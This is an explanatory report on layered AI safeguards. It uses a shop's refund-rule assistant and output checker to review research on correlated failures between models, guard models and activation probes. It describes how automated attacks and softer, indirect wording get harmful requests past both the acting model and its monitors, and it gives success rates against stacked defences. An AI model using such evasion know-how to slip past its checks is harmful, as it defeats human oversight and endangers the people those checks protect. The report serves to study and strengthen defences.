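Alotaibi and Ahmed made this kind of measurement on a stack of seven safeguards, two of which resemble the shop's layers. One is a fixed system prompt that urges the model to refuse harmful requests. The other is a guard model, a language model trained to classify text against a safety policy, which reads both the request and the response. The remaining five are two filters for odd-looking text, two probes (small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations), and a component that queries the model with several altered copies of a request and takes a vote. An automated attacker that knew which safeguard it faced tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests, in three independent runs.

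Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Same behaviours.** The attacker works on each safeguard separately, and the researchers ask whether it obtains the same harmful behaviours past both.
- **Same inputs.** Both safeguards receive identical text, as the formula for φ requires.
- **Assembled stack.** The attacker faces all the safeguards together, in their working order.

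None of these can replace another. For example, each of two safeguards may be beatable on every behaviour, but only by prompts that the other would catch.

On the same behaviours, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the fifteen pairs that didn't include the guard model. Similarly high overlap appeared without any safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack repeatedly against the unprotected model and compared which behaviours it obtained each time, φ between two runs averaged 0.620, with the three values ranging from 0.564 to 0.658. Five of the 21 safeguard pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, so no pair clearly overlapped more than repeated runs of the same attack did without safeguards.

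Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that the safeguards were not independent, but their experiment can't trace the overlap to anything in the safeguards' design. Adjusting for the difficulty of each behaviour lowered the average φ from 0.585 to 0.171, the 71% drop mentioned earlier. The share explained by difficulty was 34% on a second protected model and 48% with a different attack, so builders can't use 71% as a general correction.

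As a similar control, the shop could run its acting model twice on the same requests and calculate φ between the two sets of violations. This is a demanding standard because two runs of one model share all its quirks as well as the difficulty of the requests. The model and the checker may still share a blind spot even if their φ is lower.

The system prompt and the guard model are the closest published match to an instruction with an output checker. Their φ was 0.058, or 0.016 after adjusting for difficulty, but these low values don't establish that the two fail independently. The attack succeeded 75% of the time against the system prompt and 3% of the time (9 of 300 attempts) against the guard, and with rates that far apart φ can't exceed about 0.10. The published rates and correlations imply that the system prompt had failed on the same behaviour in 8 of the guard's 9 failures, where independence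 would predict about 7. Nine cases are too few to distinguish independence from complete overlap. The pair also differs from the shop's arrangement because the guard has its own safety policy and doesn't read the system prompt, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of shared wording.

Two safeguards can also have a high φ because neither blocks anything, rather than because they share weaknesses. In the test on identical inputs, one text filter and one probe had a φ of exactly 1 with each other, but neither had blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both passed on the unprotected model's answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed this because they had also scored the model without safeguards. The shop can make the same check by removing the refund rule from the prompt and rerunning the same requests. If the number of promises hardly changes, the instruction isn't working as a layer.

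With all seven safeguards in place, the attack succeeded so rarely that there was little to compare, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six without the guard. If the six failed independently, multiplying their separate failure rates would give an attack success rate of 14%. Counting the behaviours on which each of the six had failed when tested alone, which allows for correlation, gives 47.3%. The measured rate was 57.3%, only a little better than the 64.7% for the best of the six alone.

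The full stack also raised more false alarms than separate tests had shown. It refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Separate tests can't capture how some safeguards change what later ones receive. A shop whose software requests a new draft after each block has the same problem, and should measure leaks on the complete loop.

The two protected models, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat, date from 2023 and are far weaker than those in current products. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as the main target because its defences fail often. On Llama 2, the attack without safeguards succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 74% on Vicuna, and the three control values ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too wide a range to be useful for comparison. The numbers therefore shouldn't be applied to a current system, although the distinctions and controls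 can be. The method is also least informative about good safeguards, a problem Alotaibi and Ahmed don't solve.

### Whether the result holds against an attacker

Measuring joint failure on ordinary traffic shows how often both layers fail on typical requests. But a determined attacker chooses the requests and needs only one that defeats both layers. On this view, a low conditional miss rate or a φ near zero offers little security, because these figures summarize ordinary traffic and the attacker will look for the exceptions.

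Alotaibi and Ahmed's results support the objection. The guard model that let through 3% of attempts under the main attack let through 19% under another attack, which used about a thirtieth as many tries. They conclude that the analogy with classical reliability models fails here because those models assume a fixed distribution of inputs, which an attacker can change.

One reply is that much of what goes wrong involves no attacker. Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, honest mistakes, instructions planted by an outsider, and a model pursuing its own goals. It tuned its checker to the first two because it had examples of them from internal testing. Layers can also fail together without an attack. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that a model and its monitors tended to miss the same harmful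 requests when the wording was merely less explicit.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) give a theoretical reply in *Redundancy and diversity in security*. They consider the view that redundancy without diversity is useless against systematic attack and that diversity itself is of doubtful value. They argue that probability is a valid tool for security and that some basic results from reliability modelling carry over to it. Even if an attacker acts deliberately, the defender doesn't know who will attack, what they will try or how long they will persist, and can use probabilities to reason about that uncertainty.

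These replies justify measuring ordinary traffic, but not treating the result as a measure of security. A high miss rate on ordinary violations indicates a problem for security as well as ordinary use, since an attacker can send the same requests that customers do, but a low rate is reassuring only about ordinary use.

Security needs a separate test in which people try to break the assembled system. The builder should report what kind of attack they used, and some of the attacks should stay hidden from whoever improves the checker. Anthropic strengthened its checker against attacks that Apollo Research had shared, and Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The shop could run a smaller test by asking someone who knows the refund rule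 to spend an afternoon trying to talk the assistant into a promise.

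## Testing whether the checker catches what the model gets wrong

Most safety benchmarks score a guard model on how many harmful requests it flags, and they give equal weight to requests the acting model would have refused anyway and requests it would have answered.

Testing the whole system can also hide how little the guard does. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted a guard's own blocks separately from the refusals of the model behind it. The guard accounted for 0% to 99% of the refusals, depending on which text it was given, but a table of overall results would have described all the setups identically.

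Karne instead tests checkers on the requests that the model answers. It covers harmful requests in general, so the "rule" is whatever the model learned in safety training, and a violation is an answer that gives the harmful help.

### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used a language model to write two variants of each, giving a blunt, a direct and an indirect version. The blunt version states the harmful aim outright, the direct version states it plainly, and the indirect version only implies it, for example through a hypothetical. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, replied to each version eight times. Karne counted a version as answered if at least one of the eight replies gave the harmful help. The counts therefore show which requests can make the model fail, but overstate how often a single reply would fail.

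Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt, 71 when they were direct and 340 when they were indirect.

One objection is that indirect requests may simply be milder, so the model is right to answer them. Two people compared the three versions of 100 requests. One judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97 cases, and the other in all 100. Karne also had Gemma's answers graded against the original request instead of the softened one. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer wording. For 297 of these, it gave at least one answer that two automated graders both considered harmful. The human annotators were harsher and judged nearly every answer they saw to be harmful.

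The annotators found it harder to tell the direct and blunt versions apart. They put all three versions in the intended order only 38 and 33 times out of 100, so the contrast between indirect wording and the other two is more reliable.

### What the checkers missed

The test ran seven checkers on the same requests: four text guards, two probes on Gemma's activations, and Latent Guard, which compares the model's internal state on a request with its average state on known harmful and harmless ones. Karne set each checker's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat requests. This common false-alarm rate kept a checker from looking better just by flagging more requests.

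All seven caught a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered, at every level of explicitness. The table gives the four text guards' results on indirect requests. Its last column shows how many of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly also got past the guard.

| Guard | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged | Ratio | Leaks out of 344 |
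|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |

Reading the model's internals didn't help. The probes and Latent Guard had ratios of 2.8 to 3.2 on indirect requests and let through 259 to 270 of the 344.

gpt-oss-safeguard is the guard most like the shop's checker, because it judges text against a written policy. Its ratio of 1.1 looks close to independence, but the ratio was 2.0 on direct requests. At this threshold, between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

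Topic rather than wording might explain these ratios, if Gemma answers requests on milder topics and the guards flag the more serious ones. To check this, Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guards pooled, the ratio was above one in every category, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88, compared with 1.56 overall.

Looser thresholds narrow the gap but don't close it. The four guards' average ratio fell from 3.5 at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to 1.7 at 10%, where they still let through more than a third of the 344 requests. The false-alarm rate also depends on the traffic. Thresholds that flagged 1% of the first set of ordinary requests flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of ordinary requests from a second source. A shop that buys a guard should expect the false-alarm rate on its own customers' requests to differ from the advertised rate.

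The pattern was similar with Qwen3-32B as the acting model. It answered 482 of the indirect requests. It refused 470 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them in a softer wording, and the guards let through between 195 and 422 of these. On indirect requests, the ratios ranged from 1.0 to 3.4. This test reused the requests and the guards' verdicts, so it extends the finding to a second acting model but does not repeat the rest of the study.

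Results from a separate set of models offer some support. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B each answered between 366 and 568 persuasively worded harmful requests that both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 had passed.

### One guard through the formula

Qwen3Guard missed 60% of the 647 indirect requests. If its misses were independent of whether Gemma answered, it would also have missed 60% of the 340 requests that Gemma answered, or 204. It actually missed 74% of them, or about 252. (The 245 in the table refers to a slightly different set of requests.) The joint-failure formula gives a φ of about 0.30 for these figures, and the highest value possible with these two error rates is 0.86.

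The same calculation gives about 0.31 for Llama Guard 3, 0.16 for WildGuard and 0.08 for gpt-oss-safeguard. So the overlap is moderate at most among requests with the same kind of wording. Qwen3Guard would have let through 204 of the 340 even if its errors were independent, because it is weak on indirect wording in general.

The dependence is much stronger when the wordings are mixed. Suppose a system receives all three versions of every request, 1,941 in total. Gemma answers 22% of them and Qwen3Guard misses 24%, so if their failures were independent, we would expect about 100 joint failures. The published rates imply about 277, and φ rises to about 0.5. Some wordings make a request hard for both components, which is the effect of varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described for separately written programs.

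A builder who tests the guard on a standard benchmark could easily miss this. Of the 647 original requests, 335 were blunt and 14 were indirect. Qwen3Guard misses 1% of blunt requests. A builder who applied that rate to the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answers would expect three or four leaks instead of the actual 252.

### Explicit wording as a shared cue

According to Karne, the acting model and the guards both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm, so softer wording makes the model more likely to answer and the guards less likely to flag the request.

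To look for this inside the networks, Karne compared a model's average activations on known harmful prompts with its average on harmless ones. The difference gives a direction, and a request's position along it is a rough measure of how strongly the model represents the request as harmful. For the 344 requests, Gemma's measure was 3.8 standard deviations (calculated over ordinary requests) lower on the softer version it answered than on the blunt version it refused. Qwen3Guard's measure fell by 2.1 on the same requests.

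These readings show only that explicitness and apparent harm are correlated. Blunt wording may also contain better evidence of harm, such as a stated wish to avoid getting caught, and a guard would be right to respond to that evidence.

The steering test addresses this by changing the guard's activations but not the text. Karne calculated the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations between the indirect and blunt versions of half the requests, then added that change while the guard read indirect versions of the other half. Among requests that Gemma answers, the guard flagged 26% without the added change, 91% with half of it, and 100% with all of it. With random changes of the same size, it flagged 26% to 28%.

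Karne then calculated the change using 450 harmless requests, each written in an indirect and a blunt version. Adding half of this change raised the flag rate on the harmful requests to 70%, and adding all of it raised the rate to 96%. The harmless requests could not have given the guard any information about harm, so bluntness alone seems able to change its verdict. The effect was weaker but remained when Karne removed the part of the change that lay along the guard's harm direction. Adding half of the change then gave a flag rate of 57%, and adding all of it gave 85%.

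This result comes from one guard and one kind of intervention, and Karne presents it as consistent with the explanation, not as proof. Nobody steered Gemma, so the evidence about Gemma is that rewording changes its behaviour. But the indirect versions differ from the blunt ones in more than explicitness. They are longer, with a median of 46 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 32, and some use a fictional frame or a pretext. Any of these differences might be part of what the model and the guards both respond to.

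### Stacking guards on a fixed false-alarm budget

A second guard might catch what the first one misses, but a system that blocks a request whenever either guard flags it also has the false alarms of both.

WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard were the best pair when each guard was set at its own 1% threshold. Together they let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone, but their combined false-alarm rate was 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone would let through 116, so adding WildGuard stopped eight more requests.

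Karne had to make both thresholds stricter to bring a pair's combined rate back to 1%. The best of the 21 possible pairs then let through 163 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard did by itself, and all seven checkers together let through 184. Averaging two checkers' scores, instead of blocking when either one flags a request, helped only one pair, which then let through 133.

Karne attributes this to the checkers missing the same kinds of request. Fifteen of the 21 pairs did miss together more often than would be expected if their misses were independent, but usually not by much. The best pair had 163 leaks. With independent misses it would be expected to have 149, only four fewer than the single guard's 153, so the stricter thresholds explain most of the disappointing result.

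The overlap can still be harmful. The comparison covers only requests that got past Gemma in a softer wording, so it leaves out the dependence that arises because soft wording is hard for every checker. The Qwen3Guard calculation showed that this omitted part can be larger than the part the comparison measures.

### Retraining a guard on matched wordings

If guards rely on how explicit a request is, training might remove that reliance. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma answers 105 of those 197 when they are indirect. Karne reset the threshold for each version of the guard so that it flagged 1% of ordinary requests. The last column of the table covers harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

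| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | False alarms on indirect harmless requests | False alarms on alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

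The 98% recall comes from a guard whose training data included indirect wording only in harmful requests. The guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, and it flagged about one in six indirectly phrased harmless requests. When the harmless training requests also came in three wordings, recall fell nine points to 89%, and nearly all of those false alarms disappeared. The 89% is therefore the figure to use for a guard that serves ordinary customers.

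The guard still raised too many false alarms on harmless requests containing alarming words. The last row of the table shows the effect of adding such requests to its training, along with a penalty for moving its verdicts on harmless text away from those of the original guard. This halved the false alarms on alarming words, but they were still well above the original rate.

A more common remedy for false alarms made the guard miss more harmful requests. Karne took 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from an existing benchmark and added them to the training data that had both kinds of request in three wordings. Average recall on 24 other benchmarks fell from 55% to 44%, the original guard's level. The added requests are mostly indirect and all labeled "safe", so the guard apparently learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of safety. When Karne added the same examples to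 the harmful requests in their original wording, the guard's recall on indirect requests that the model had answered fell to 4%.

The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of wording. On requests that use persuasion, such as an appeal to authority, the original guard caught 8%, the version with 89% recall caught 36%, and the version with the penalty caught 23%. The 89% is a favourable estimate because the 197 test requests came from the same rewriting procedure as the training data.

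Llama Guard 3 gave similar results but wrongly flagged more harmless requests. Training on both kinds of request in three wordings raised its recall on answered indirect requests from 5% to about 90%, but it then flagged 30% of the harmless requests that contained alarming words. Using the penalty and extra examples lowered that to 13%.

If a shop trains its own checker and every vague draft in the training set contains a forbidden promise, the checker may block any answer that sounds vague. The training set should include both vague and plain examples of forbidden promises and of acceptable answers.

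### Checkers that read the answer

The overlap in Karne's study arose without any shared rule text. Gemma had no system prompt, and the checkers relied on their own training or policies, so wording a model's instruction and its checker's differently would not necessarily remove this kind of overlap. But all seven checkers judged only the request, not Gemma's reply. The shop's checker reads the draft reply, and a promise of a refund may be easy to recognise there however the customer asked for it.

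There is good evidence that the answer contains information the request lacks. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 pairs of requests and answers from seven small open models. At least 93% of the answers to requests labelled malicious were safe. Only 8.5% of the requests drew a harmful answer from any model, and of those only 3.5% drew one from all seven, so a guard that sees only the request can't tell which model will fail on it. Guards trained on these pairs scored up to 0.885 when they could read the answer and between 0.05 and 0.51 when they couldn't. (The score summarises the trade-off between misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

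A guard that sees the answer may still make little use of it. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe an output guard that scores an answer while the model is writing it. They tested an early version on 332 requests, each with one safe and one harmful answer. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of the pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. When it flagged a harmful answer, it typically did so about 40 tokens before the harmful part began.

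The guard relied heavily on the request, but it also used the answer. If it had ignored the answer completely, it could not have told any of the pairs apart, and it got 46 right. Lenin and colleagues' conclusion that the guard was judging the request is therefore a little too strong. The training data explains why it relied so heavily on the request. In 98% of the unsafe examples, the answer was harmful from its first token, so the guard could do well without reading further.

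Training the guard on matched safe and harmful answers to the same request cut the share of harmful answers it missed on six benchmarks from 30.2% to 19.5%, and reduced false alarms by 38%. In an early attempt, the safe and harmful answers in the training pairs came from different models. The guard's accuracy on the test pairs rose to 88%, but its benchmark score barely moved. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognise which model wrote the answer. If the shop builds matched drafts to train or test its checker, the same person or model should write both halves of each pair.

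An output guard that relies on the request to judge an answer could repeat the mistakes of a request guard. If a mildly worded request gets a harmful answer, the mild wording may make the guard less suspicious of the answer. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this in a test covering English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Llama Guard 3 misjudged over 99% of the pairs in which a harmless request received a harmful answer.

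That figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers counted disputed requests as safe and disputed answers as harmful, so many of these pairs may be borderline. Hiding a harmless request from the guard made little difference to its verdict, which suggests that it had trouble with the answers themselves. Seeing a harmful request made more difference. In 16% of the pairs where both request and answer were harmful, the guard recognised the request as harmful but passed the answer. This rose to 26% when it judged the answer without seeing the request, so it had evidently been using the request to recognise some of the harmful answers.

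The answer can also contain misleading cues. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that output guards tend to treat refusal language as a sign of safety.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guards on requests, on the reasoning that models write before answering, and on final answers. The average F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 75.8 for requests, 66.3 for reasoning and 70.5 for answers. Some of this difference may come from the mix of examples. About 57% of the requests were unsafe, compared with 45% of the answers, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 73 on requests and 62 on answers. The results therefore don't show whether guards judge answers more or less reliably than requests.

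*TRACE* also can't show whether a guard catches a particular model's mistakes. It pools the answers of four models, two of which had their refusal behaviour removed, and three other language models supplied most of the labels.

The shop could adapt Karne's design to its own drafts. Staff would write each promise of a refund once plainly and once vaguely, and keep only the pairs in which a reasonable customer would take both versions as a promise. They would do the same for acceptable answers, to test whether the checker flags answers just for being vague. Then they would count how many of the acting model's real promises are vague. It seems plausible that a model told never to promise a refund would break that rule mostly in vague language, and that a checker would miss mostly vague promises, but the evidence on harmful requests isn't enough to establish either claim for a refund rule.

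## Deciding whether the instruction and the checker should use the same words

The shop's two layers share a rule text, unlike Karne's model and guards, so a defect in the sentence "Never promise a customer a refund" affects both. Writing a separate text for the checker might remove this cause of joint failure, but the evidence for that is mostly indirect, and a second text has drawbacks.

### How one sentence can mislead both layers

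The simplest defect is an omission. The shop doesn't want its assistant to promise any payment before staff have seen the goods, but whoever wrote the rule was thinking of refunds. Suppose the assistant drafts "We'll add £40 of store credit to your account today." The rule doesn't forbid this, so the acting model has no reason to avoid it and the checker no reason to block it. Both have applied the rule correctly, and a better model in either place would make no difference.

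A checker that has the full policy can catch violations that a checker with only part of it misses. *NOMOS* (2026) describes program checks that decide whether an AI agent's action complies with a written policy. The checks encoded 16 clauses of one policy and 11 of another. A language model that judged the same actions against the full policies flagged 14 that the checks had passed, under clauses that the checks didn't encode. One kind of flagged action was changing a trip's origin or destination. The language model was not especially reliable, and in 30 of its 77 disagreements with the checks it was wrong about a structural clause. It flagged the 14 actions because it had the more complete text, so rewording the 27 encoded clauses would not have helped the checks flag them.

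A rule can also cover the case but leave room for a lenient reading. Someone could read "should" in the draft "The money should be back by Friday" as a forecast and conclude that the assistant has promised nothing. If the acting model and the checker both read the rule this way, the customer receives what looks to most people like a promise.

The same draft, which contains neither "promise" nor "refund", can get through because both layers follow the letter of the rule. An acting model that treats the rule as a ban on two words will avoid them, and a checker that looks for those words will find nothing. This may be the worst possibility, because the instruction pushes the model towards the phrasings that a checker with the same text is least able to recognise. *CAPE* (2025), a proposal for training models to comply with written policies, lists the similar risk that models might learn to satisfy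 a policy's letter while violating its spirit, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

Suppose the shop gives the checker a different text: "Do not lead a customer to expect their money back before staff have inspected the goods." This covers the Friday draft whether or not "should" counts as a promise, and it doesn't depend on either of the two words. But it still leaves out store credit. A second author who also had only refunds in mind will leave the same gap as the first.

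### The case for keeping one text

A shared text gives the instruction and the checker one standard. With separate texts, the checker may block answers that the instruction allows. For example, if the acting model writes "Refunds usually take five days once staff approve them", the checker might block the answer because it could lead the customer to expect money. If asked for a new draft, the model may produce much the same answer because it has no information about what to change. An auditor who finds a leak must also first work out which text states the shop's policy.

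Engineers who build safety-critical software met the same problem when they tried giving separate teams separate specifications. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) was uncertain whether this helped and warned that the specifications might not be equivalent. He wrote that in practice a project would use a single good specification method unless someone could show mathematically that the different versions matched. That kind of proof isn't available for two English sentences about refunds.

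Making one text clearer may achieve more than adding another, as in the earlier worked example of an ambiguous rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that builders can reduce ambiguity. The researchers asked five open models whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then told all five models to interpret the five most disputed rules in the same way, for example narrowly. This usually reduced the disagreement, though for some rules only a few of the twelve approaches they tried did so.

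Judges can agree and still be wrong. Five judges who have all been told to read "promise" narrowly could agree to pass the Friday draft, so the guidance has to state what the rule's author meant by the word.

Two models can read the same text quite differently, which also weakens the argument from a common standard. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge 5,000 responses against the whole of OpenAI's model spec, the long public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several judges, was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

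A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 found no false statements in the curriculum and judged it compliant. Claude 4 Sonnet thought that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked such disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in interpretation rather than oversight. They had generated the requests to force a choice between competing values, so models would probably agree more often when applying a plain rule to ordinary customers' requests.

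If models read the same sentence differently, as this result suggests, sharing it between the shop's two layers does less to create a common standard, but also less to make both layers fail together. But the three judges came from three developers, and two layers built on one model may read a text more alike.

### Programs written from one specification

Software engineers have a longer record of what happens when several parties work from one text. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed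 on less than 1% of inputs, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures.

Knight and Leveson don't think any of the common faults came from the shared specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. In one of these faults, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the arithmetic has limited precision. In another, programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. If Knight and Leveson are right, the difficulty was in the geometry, and 27 differently worded specifications would have led to much the same failures.

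In several other experiments, the fault did lie in the specification. Bishop reports that a large share of the faults in most early experiments were similar across versions, and that the specification was their major cause. In one experiment on reactor shutdown software, the specification accounted for only 12 of the 104 faults found, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* covers twenty programs with seven similar faults among them. Most were trivial and easy to detect, and the only two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification.

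The shutdown experiment suggests how a shop could gain false confidence from its tests. Somebody who writes test cases from the rule text will think of many ways to promise a refund, and the shop will fix whatever failures those tests reveal. But the store-credit failure will remain, because the rule text doesn't mention store credit and so nobody will have written a test for it.

But an ambiguous text doesn't always make its readers fail in the same way. In another project that Bishop reviews, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor protection software. Testing the finished programs against each other revealed only faults caused by omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in only one program each, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and two appeared in two programs. An unclear rule becomes a common cause of failure only when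 both readers misinterpret it in the same way.

### The same specification in the hands of coding agents

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the 1986 specification word for word. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of the 48 failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

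Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen launch conditions. Both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. A smaller group came from two conditions about angles. The specification leaves open which of two equivalent ways a program should use to measure the angle, and the choice matters once the program compares numbers with limited precision.

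Ron and colleagues write that most of the errors trace back to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis of the faults supports a weaker claim. The most common mistake is bad geometry, and the ambiguity explains only some of the rest. The ambiguous passage concerns angles and limited precision. Knight and Leveson had blamed errors in nearly the same area on the programmers' grasp of numerical analysis and found the text not at fault. The two teams studied the same document and disagreed about which errors came from unclear text and which from the reader. Anyone who sorts leaks into "unclear rule" and "checker error" will have the same trouble.

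Redundancy still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let each group decide by majority. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48. Voting could not correct a mistake that two members of a group shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Similarly, the shop's checker can be well worth having even if it shares its wording with the instruction, but mainly for catching violations that have nothing to do with that wording.

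### Why rewording by the same author may not be enough

In one experiment, Kelly and Avizienis had teams write 18 programs from three specifications, each written in a different language, one of them English. The programs still had 21 related faults. Knight and Leveson point out that the same person wrote all three specifications, "so independence was syntactic only". An author who has forgotten a case will leave it out of every version, and will make the same assumptions in each about what is obvious.

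The objection applies equally when a shop asks a language model to paraphrase its rule. The model may replace "promise" with "guarantee", but it works only from the finished sentence, which doesn't mention the shop's concern about store credit.

More detail isn't a sure remedy either. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson discuss a rival experiment whose 64-page specification dictated algorithms and data structures. They argue that the resulting programs differed in little more than syntax and so were poorly protected against errors in the design. Similarly, if a shop's rule lists ten forbidden phrases, both layers will behave more consistently, but a promise worded another way may pass both. Stating the rule's purpose alongside the examples gives each layer a basis for judging new phrases.

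None of these experiments isolates the effect of sharing the specification. *Reliability via N-version programming?* notes that people often suspect a shared specification of contributing to common mistakes, but its author knows of no published study of the question.

### How language models react to a reworded policy

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) directly tests how rewording a policy affects a language model judge. The researchers kept the recorded behaviour of AI agents fixed and changed only the policy that the judge read. Some rewrites altered the sentence structure, some replaced words with synonyms, and some moved exceptions from the middle of a clause to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including its scope and exceptions. The researchers also reran the original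 prompt to measure how often verdicts changed without any rewording, and subtracted that rate from the results.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed on a rerun | Further changes, all equivalent rewrites | Further changes, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 6.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 9.1 points |
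| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points |

The paper's headline figure is 9.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Flash reached 10.4 points when the sentence structure changed, but that judge often returned verdicts that the software couldn't parse. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the five, changed its verdicts no more after a rewrite than after a rerun.

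Weng and colleagues also compared which cases flipped for the four smaller judges. For every pair of judges, fewer than a fifth of the cases that flipped for either judge flipped for both. This is weak evidence against the idea that an awkward wording makes all models fail at once. The comparison covered only judges, though, and nobody checked whether the wordings that flip a judge's verdict also make an acting model break the rule.

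*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for a shared lenient reading. It tested six judges on 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's model spec. Each judge applied every rule to 500 conversations, once with the rule alone and once with the other 56 alongside it. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the verdicts shifted by more than chance would explain, almost always towards leniency. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw all 57 rules.

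The six judges came from several developers and shifted in the same direction, so a long prompt could make an acting model and its checker lenient together. That remains an inference, because Liao and colleagues tested no acting models. They also had no correct answers to compare with, and some of the largest shifts concerned style instructions such as "Be warm", where the stricter verdict may well have been the wrong one. Still, the study suggests a simple change for the shop to test, which is to give the checker only the refund rule, in the same words the acting model sees, instead of the whole system prompt.

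For most rules, the judges that He and colleagues tested had the opposite tendency, favoring broad readings based on the rule's purpose. A checker with that tendency would probably catch the Friday draft. So a shared tendency can produce false alarms as easily as missed violations, and its direction seems to depend on the rule and the surrounding text.

### Useful diversity, strictness and noise

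A new wording may make the checker catch more of the acting model's violations because verdicts vary from run to run, not because the wording differs from the model's instruction. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this variation accounts for everything Weng and colleagues observed. A team that wanted to catch more violations could run the same checker prompt twice and block a draft if either run flags it, though this would also raise more false alarms.

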